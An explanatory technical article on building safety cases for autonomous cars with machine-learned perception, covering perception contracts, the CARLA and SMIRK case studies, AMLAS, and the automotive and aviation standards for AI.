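Suppose the braking car's module can overestimate the distance by a factor of up to 1.4, which was too much for the original proof. If the module returns 42 m, the true distance could be as low as 30 m, so the corrected car brakes. It therefore always brakes by the time the obstacle is 30 m away, as it would with perfect perception. When the estimate is accurate, however, it brakes at 42 m and stops 19.5 m short of the obstacle.

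The proof that the method is safe assumes that the module conforms to the contract, and that any command that keeps the car safe in a riskier state also keeps it safe in a less risky one. Braking meets the second assumption if the only danger is ahead. Steering may not, because turning right may save a car near the left edge of its lane but endanger one near the right edge. One of Miao and colleagues' examples measures risk by distance from the lane centre, which makes both cars equally risky.

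Inverting the contract also doesn't easily correct misses. If the contract allows the module to miss an obstacle at 25 m, then an output of "no obstacle" is consistent with an obstacle at 25 m, and a car that always assumed the riskiest state consistent with the output would brake on an empty road.

#### The cruise-control experiment

Miao and colleagues tested the method in the CARLA simulator on a car that had to stay in its lane and keep its distance from the car ahead. They combined three tracks, six weather conditions and three steering controllers into 54 scenarios. To learn the inverted contract, they collected about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates in three hours of simulated driving and trained a Bayesian neural network on them. The network's parameters are random, so running it repeatedly on one estimate gives a set of possible states.

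The car was safe in all 54 scenarios with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear skies when it used the real perception networks. The correction kept it safe in those nine and in 33 of the other 45.

| Steering controller | Unsafe without correction | Made safe by the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit, which steers towards a point ahead | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley, which uses heading and distance from the lane centre | 15 | 12 |
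| Simplified geometric controller | 15 | 15 |

In the logs of the 12 remaining failures, the true state was sometimes outside the set that the Bayesian network had produced, so the proof did not apply. On test data from new scenarios, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. But the third controller was safe on every track in the same weather, so the weather and the perception networks cannot fully explain the failures. The other two controllers may have brought the car into states that were rare in the training data. They may also have tolerated wrong estimates less well.

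In the 33 recovered scenarios, the corrected car took 2.8 per cent longer to finish on average than a car with perfect perception, which suggests that the correction did not make the car stop or slow down much. However, short, harsh interventions may barely affect completion time, and in one scenario the corrected car steered much more sharply than necessary on a short stretch of curve.

### What survives a new network

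Engineers can respond to a shift by retraining the network on images from the new conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) notes that detecting a shift may require developers to retrain the perception model and the detector, and to revise the safety case. How much they must redo depends on how they divided the evidence.

| Evidence | After a new network version | After a change to the controller or brakes |
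|---|---|---|
| Proof that the contract keeps the car safe | Still valid | Redo |
| Measurements of how often estimates satisfy the contract | Redo | Still valid if sampled state by state; redo if they came from whole runs |
| Interval model: which cells can follow which | Still valid | Redo |
| Interval model: probabilities of each estimate | Check against new data | Still valid if sampled state by state |
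| Proof of a bound on the network's estimates for a set of images | Redo | Still valid |
| Simulated tests | Reuse the scenes, rerun the tests | Reuse the scenes, rerun the tests |
| Failure monitor trained on the network's internal values | Retrain and test again | Still usable, but test it on the new runs |

Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor falls in the last row, because they trained it on one fixed version of a detector. A monitor that checks only weather or position does not depend on the network. A new camera affects the evidence much as a new network does, because it can change the estimates even if the software stays the same.

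Peper and colleagues designed their check for new environments, but it only needs pairs of true and estimated states, so a developer could also use it on a retrained network. The developer would run the new version on images with known distances and check whether its error rates lie inside the old intervals. If they do, the model checker's result still applies. If not, the developer has to compute new intervals and run the model checker again, but can keep the rest of the model.

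Reusing the same recordings to test every version gradually weakens the evidence. Suppose a test wrongly passes an inadequate network 5 per cent of the time. If a developer tries 20 inadequate versions and the results are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 64 per cent. That version may pass only because it suits those recordings, so the final test needs recordings that the developer has not used to choose between versions.

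Zheng and colleagues recommend treating contracts as versioned documents that change along with the model, its training data and its operational domain. A carmaker would then know which version of the model each measurement belongs to. This matters most when cars on the road run different versions.

Simplex can limit the risk while developers gather evidence about a new version. Its designers proposed it partly for testing new controllers and updating control software during operation. If the braking car's monitor and safe controller use lidar and do not depend on the camera network, the evidence for them remains valid when the network changes. The carmaker could then install a new network before gathering as much evidence as it had for the old one, provided the safe controller can handle every failure of the new network in time.

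## How is the combined evidence turned into a safety case?

Before a car with learned perception goes on sale, its manufacturer has to convince outsiders, such as regulators and independent assessors, that it is safe enough. A safety case connects proofs, failure estimates and test results, none of which is sufficient alone because each relies on conditions that other evidence has to support. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, use a common definition of a safety case: a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment.

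For the braking car, the main parts could look like this:

- **Claim:** the car does not hit a stationary obstacle.
- **Context:** dry roads, daylight, a speed of 15 m/s, and particular versions of the camera, the network and the brakes.
- **Argument:** the car stops in time if the estimated distance never exceeds 1.2 times the true distance, and the perception module meets this condition. The two smaller claims together imply the main one.
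- **Evidence:** a proof for the claim about stopping, and recorded approaches with known distances for the claim about the module.

Developers also list their assumptions, such as a deceleration of 6 m/s². Many draw the whole structure as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with a box for each claim and lines down to the evidence, so a reader can see which claims lack evidence. The claim's context also matters, because without the words "dry roads", the same proof and recordings would appear to support a claim that is false on a wet road, where the car needs 31.9 m to stop.

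### The AMLAS method

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a machine-learned component. It starts from the safety requirements for the whole system and has six stages:

1. Decide which of the system's requirements the learned component has to help meet, given the other components and the environment.
2. Turn these into measurable requirements on the model's performance and robustness.
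3. Specify the data, then collect separate sets for development, for the developers' own tests and for independent verification.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for each choice.
5. Verify each requirement with data the developers have not seen, with a formal proof, or with both.
6. Install the model in the system, test them together and plan for the errors that remain.

At the end of each stage, developers fill in a template for that part of the argument. If a test fails, they may have to go back and change the data or even the requirements.

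The second stage is important because, as Hawkins and colleagues point out, developers can measure a model's performance but generally not its risk, so they have to translate one into the other. Misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 mph is more dangerous than misreading it as 30 mph, although both count as one error. The method also assumes that the system's own requirements are correct, which the manufacturer has to support in a separate safety case for the whole vehicle.

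### SMIRK, a public example

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies all six stages to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system. SMIRK exists only in a simulator, but its code, 185 GB of images and test reports are public, so anyone can check the safety argument.

A simulated radar tracks objects ahead. When a collision is less than four seconds away at the current speeds, SMIRK sends the latest camera image to a detection network. If the network finds a pedestrian, a second network checks whether the object resembles the training data, and a few rules check that the detection is plausible, for example that the pedestrian is not in the air. If the detection passes all these checks, the car brakes with full force.

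The team kept the operational design domain very small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic. At most one pedestrian appears, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

#### Hazards and requirements

Workshop participants identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, who could be killed, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team called ghost braking. Ghost braking is slightly less severe, but the driver has almost no chance to counteract it.

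The team derived two requirements for the learned component. It must recognise pedestrians in all valid scenarios once a collision is less than four seconds away, and it must reject objects that do not resemble the training data. The team made these requirements testable by setting numerical targets, the main one being 93 per cent accuracy for pedestrians within 80 m.

In this step, the team replaced "all valid scenarios" with a detection rate of 93 per cent. They took the figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and checked it in a feasibility study and in simulator tests, but nobody calculated how many misses the car could tolerate. The four-second threshold comes from an earlier braking system, and the team compared it with braking distances at different speeds.

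An error budget would have supplied that number. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 78 m in four seconds. SMIRK's car would need about 36 m of that to stop if it had the same brakes as the car in the braking example. Over the remaining 41 m or so, it would take about 20 images at 10 images per second. If a pedestrian is already standing in the road, the car could therefore fail to detect them in many images in a row and still stop in time.

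#### Data and training

The team required the data to be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, the images had to show pedestrians from 10 to 100 m away and from every angle, and each labelled box could be at most 10 per cent larger than necessary.

Scripts generated 4,928 scenes using eight human figures and 100 scenes using five geometric shapes, which represented objects that should not trigger the brakes. The camera car was stationary in every scene. Each human figure appeared in only one of the three data sets. The development set contained two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and the verification set contained a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.

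The detector is YOLOv5s, a widely available network with about 7.5 million parameters. After training it on the development images, the team set the confidence threshold for reporting a pedestrian so that false positives stayed at 0.1 per cent of the validation images.

#### The detector for unfamiliar objects

SMIRK uses an autoencoder to reject objects unlike the training data. An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs it. It learns to do this well for images like those it was trained on, so a large difference between an image and its reconstruction suggests the object is unfamiliar.

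The team first gave the autoencoder the entire camera image. This helped detect nightfall or heavy fog, but a cone on the road changed too little of the image to affect the result. The final version receives only the contents of the detected box, stretched to a standard shape. It was unreliable at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 m away.

#### Component tests

Engineers from a partner company, who had not helped develop the network, tested it on 208,884 verification images. They counted a detection as correct if the area shared by its box and the labelled box was at least half the total area the two boxes covered.

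| Measure | Target | Detector alone | Detector and autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of all images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m, as a share of all images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

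The detector alone produced too many false positives. The autoencoder solved this by rejecting every geometric shape, but it also rejected pedestrians, which raised misses within 80 m from 210 to 2,972. All the additional misses were of pedestrians closer than 50 m. Most were of the construction worker, whose misses rose from 54 to 2,600. His work clothes may have differed too much from the casual and business clothes in the autoencoder's training data.

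After SMIRK rejects an object, it also treats that object as unfamiliar from then on. Wrongly rejecting a pedestrian once therefore prevents the car from braking for them, even with a budget of 20 missed images. This safeguard against ghost braking makes the missed-pedestrian hazard worse.

The last row of the table also has a problem. The written requirement is that 99 per cent of sequences have at most one miss, so at most 1 per cent may have more. The measured figure is 2.3 per cent, so the combined component fails the requirement. Borg and colleagues report that it passes because they compare the figure with a limit of 3 per cent.

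The remaining false positives within 80 m were mostly detections of distant children whose predicted boxes overlapped the labelled ones by less than half. Braking would have been right in these cases, so a false positive in a component test does not necessarily mean ghost braking.

#### Tests of the whole system

For the simulator tests, the team listed the possible positions, distances, appearances, speeds and walking directions of a pedestrian, and the possible speeds of the car, which gave 2,430 combinations. The team chose 25 tests that cover every pair of values, and 13 similar tests with geometric shapes. It then repeated all 38 tests with the numbers changed at random by up to 10 per cent.

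SMIRK started braking in every pedestrian test and never braked for a shape. In the 25 original pedestrian tests, it braked as soon as the radar reported an imminent collision. The car still hit the pedestrian in two of them:

- A pedestrian started 15 m ahead, and braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the impact.
- A pedestrian ran towards the car from 20 m ahead, and the speed fell only from 16 to 15.99 m/s.

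The paper does not explain why the car lost almost no speed in the second case but lost nearly 8 m/s over a shorter distance in the first. Both tests count as passed because SMIRK only has to start braking, not avoid the collision.

Fifty successful pedestrian tests are also weak evidence that failures are rare. Even if the team had drawn the scenarios at random, the tests would rule out only failure rates above about 6 per cent.

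#### What Borg and colleagues do not claim

Borg and colleagues claim to have shown how to provide enough evidence that the learned component is safe within its operational design domain. They stress, however, that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle, and they have not systematically analysed which parts of the argument would still hold for one. The safety case does not cover deliberate attacks or pedestrians who sit or lie on the road.

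They name several weaknesses in the simulated data. Apart from moving clouds, the scenes hardly vary, so the network has seen very few things that are not pedestrians. All human figures share one radar signature and all shapes share another, which may have affected the system tests. They relied on tests because they considered formal methods less mature for networks as complex as YOLOv5.

### Where the braking car's evidence fits

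The braking car's developers have some kinds of evidence that SMIRK lacks. Each fits into AMLAS but leaves a gap that other evidence has to fill.

| Evidence | Claim it supports | AMLAS stage | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract proof | If the module's estimates stay within the contract, the car stops | 2, requirements | Whether the estimates stay within it, and whether the brakes match the model |
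| Markov-chain estimate | The measured error rates keep the probability of a collision below the system's target | Links 5, verification, to the system's requirements | Whether errors persist between frames, and whether the test images represent the road |
| Falsification campaign | The complete car meets its requirement in a wide range of simulated scenes | 6, deployment | Features that nobody listed, the failure rate on the road, and differences between the simulator and the road |
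| Runtime monitor | The car responds safely when the module makes an error | 6, deployment | Errors on ordinary-looking images, and the harm from false alarms |

The contract proof could improve on current practice in the second stage. According to Hawkins and colleagues, developers usually rely on expert reviews and simulation to check that a component's requirements will keep the system safe. A contract proof checks this for every state in the model. It would also have given SMIRK's team a reason for choosing a particular target.

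The Markov chain's assumptions need the most careful statement, because its result depends heavily on whether misses persist from frame to frame. An argument that treats misses as independent needs a separate claim of independence, with recorded sequences as evidence.

A falsification campaign is most useful when it finds a failure. A collision in the simulator, for example, is a counterexample to the main claim, so the developers have to change the system or narrow the context.

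For the fifth stage, AMLAS accepts tests, formal proofs or both, but developers also need a claim that connects this evidence to the real machine. For tests, they must claim that the test platform is representative of the one in use. For proofs, they must claim that the formal model represents the trained network and that the assumptions about the surroundings are valid. The AMLAS template has a box for each of these claims but gives no guidance on how to support them. The claims correspond to the gaps between simulator and road, and between surrogate and camera.

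Setting out the argument can also show where two good pieces of evidence need a third. Suppose recorded approaches show that the camera module breaks its contract in at most 5 per cent of cases, and a lidar backup stops the car in 90 per cent of all approaches. If the two fail independently, at most 0.5 per cent of approaches end in a collision. But if heavy spray disturbs both sensors, the backup may fail whenever the camera module does, and up to 5 per cent of approaches could end in a collision. To claim 0.5 per cent, the developers would have to test the backup on the approaches in which the camera module failed.

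### What the rules ask for

Several standards apply to a car like this. ISO 26262, last revised in 2018, covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics or software. A car whose network misses an obstacle in low sun may have no such malfunction, because every part works as designed.

ISO 21448 fills this gap by covering hazards that arise from the limits of a correctly working system and from foreseeable misuse. Borg and colleagues started using it when it was still a draft, and ISO published the full standard in 2022. Under the standard, a manufacturer looks for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour and tests the known dangerous scenarios. It then searches for unknown ones, estimates how likely the car is to encounter one, and changes the design if the remaining risk is too high.

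ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers AI in series-production road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster than a full standard, and ISO already lists it as due for revision. It describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue that the risk is acceptable. It concentrates on machine learning but does not detail particular methods such as deep neural networks.

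UL 4600, a US standard first published in 2020 for autonomous vehicles and similar products, is built around the safety case. It requires one, along with an independent assessment, but does not prescribe how to design or test the system.

Aviation is at an earlier stage. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act. The Czech aviation authority's notice *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) dates their publication for comment to 10 November 2025. They follow EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. Level 1 AI assists a person and level 2 AI works together with one, so a system that lands an aircraft without a pilot would fall outside both. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that EASA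 planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard on machine learning in aircraft systems, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE opened a draft for comments in August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). That month, the two bodies aimed to publish in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). However, the working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Supporting material and a document on use cases are due in June 2027.

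#### Proofs and probabilities as evidence

These documents allow formal and probabilistic evidence about perception, but a developer cannot count on an assessor accepting it. Borg and colleagues observe that standards such as ISO 21448 set high-level requirements and leave each organisation to decide how to collect evidence and argue that it is sufficient. ISO 21448 does require the manufacturer to estimate the likelihood of unknown dangerous scenarios. That estimate concerns the whole car, so a Markov-chain result could contribute to it but not replace it. According to ISO, the draft of ISO/PAS 8800 has a section on metrics, measurements and thresholds, where a measured bound on the module's errors would fit.

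DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for conventional aircraft software, already allows developers to replace some tests with formal proofs. ED-324 will show how far the aviation industry is willing to extend this to neural networks.

AMLAS, which is guidance with no legal force, explicitly accepts formal proofs. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to justify that the property they prove represents the safety requirement. This justification would be hard for a robustness proof about small pixel changes but easier for a contract proof, which refers to distances and braking.

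### Arguing towards a wanted conclusion

In 2006, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Its safety case had missed the danger. An official review in 2009 found that the people who produced the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because it had flown for decades.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases because someone whose task is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for evidence that it is. She would rather have engineers look for ways in which the system could be unsafe.

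The mismatch between 1 and 3 per cent in SMIRK may be a simple mistake, but it shows how such a problem can get past review and testing. The team formally reviewed the requirements, and engineers who had not developed the network ran the tests, yet the report still recorded the requirement as met.

#### Independent review

Defenders reply that the quality of a safety case depends on who checks it. Hawkins and colleagues want more independent verification for more critical models, and suggest that separate teams or even separate organisations should develop and verify a model. SMIRK's testers worked for a different company from the developers, but both companies belonged to the same research project, so the testers were not fully independent.

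Outsiders can check the argument and find the mismatch in SMIRK only because Borg and colleagues published the safety case. Although SMIRK runs only in a simulator, the industrial partners were reluctant to put their names on anything that might imply liability. The researchers therefore largely removed the records of who had contributed what, and they accept that this weakens their study. A manufacturer with a car on the market has stronger reasons to keep its safety case private, so a regulator or a paid assessor may be the only outside reader.

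Reviewers can also attack the argument. A falsification campaign suits this, especially if it is run by people who did not build the system and who get credit for each collision they find. They could search for scenes that violate an assumption in the safety case.

#### Putting a number on doubt

Another reply is to state how much doubt remains. Suppose an assessor believes that the argument is sound with probability 1 − x, and that a sound argument limits the probability of a collision in one approach to y. In the worst case, an unsound argument means a certain collision. The assessor's overall probability of a collision is then at most

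x + (1 − x) × y

For the contract proof, y is zero if its assumptions hold, but 1 per cent doubt about those assumptions still leaves a bound of 1 per cent. To claim fewer than one collision in a million approaches on this basis, the assessor would have to be 99.9999 per cent sure that the brakes, road and calibration images are as assumed. Nobody is likely to be that sure, so reducing y further would achieve very little.

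The bound is pessimistic, because a false assumption doesn't always cause a collision. If the brakes reach only 5.5 m/s² instead of 6 m/s², the car needs 24.2 m to stop. Under the contract with a factor of 1.2, the latest brake command comes with 24.25 m left, so the car still stops in time. Developers can therefore reduce doubt by designing in a margin and showing how far each assumption can be wrong before the claim fails.

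A more basic objection is that x is a judgement, and an assessor who wants the car approved can choose a small value. Zheng and colleagues' advice against merging all the evidence into one confidence score applies here too. Separate values for each assumption, with reasons, are more useful because a critic can then dispute the value for wet brakes without rejecting the whole case.
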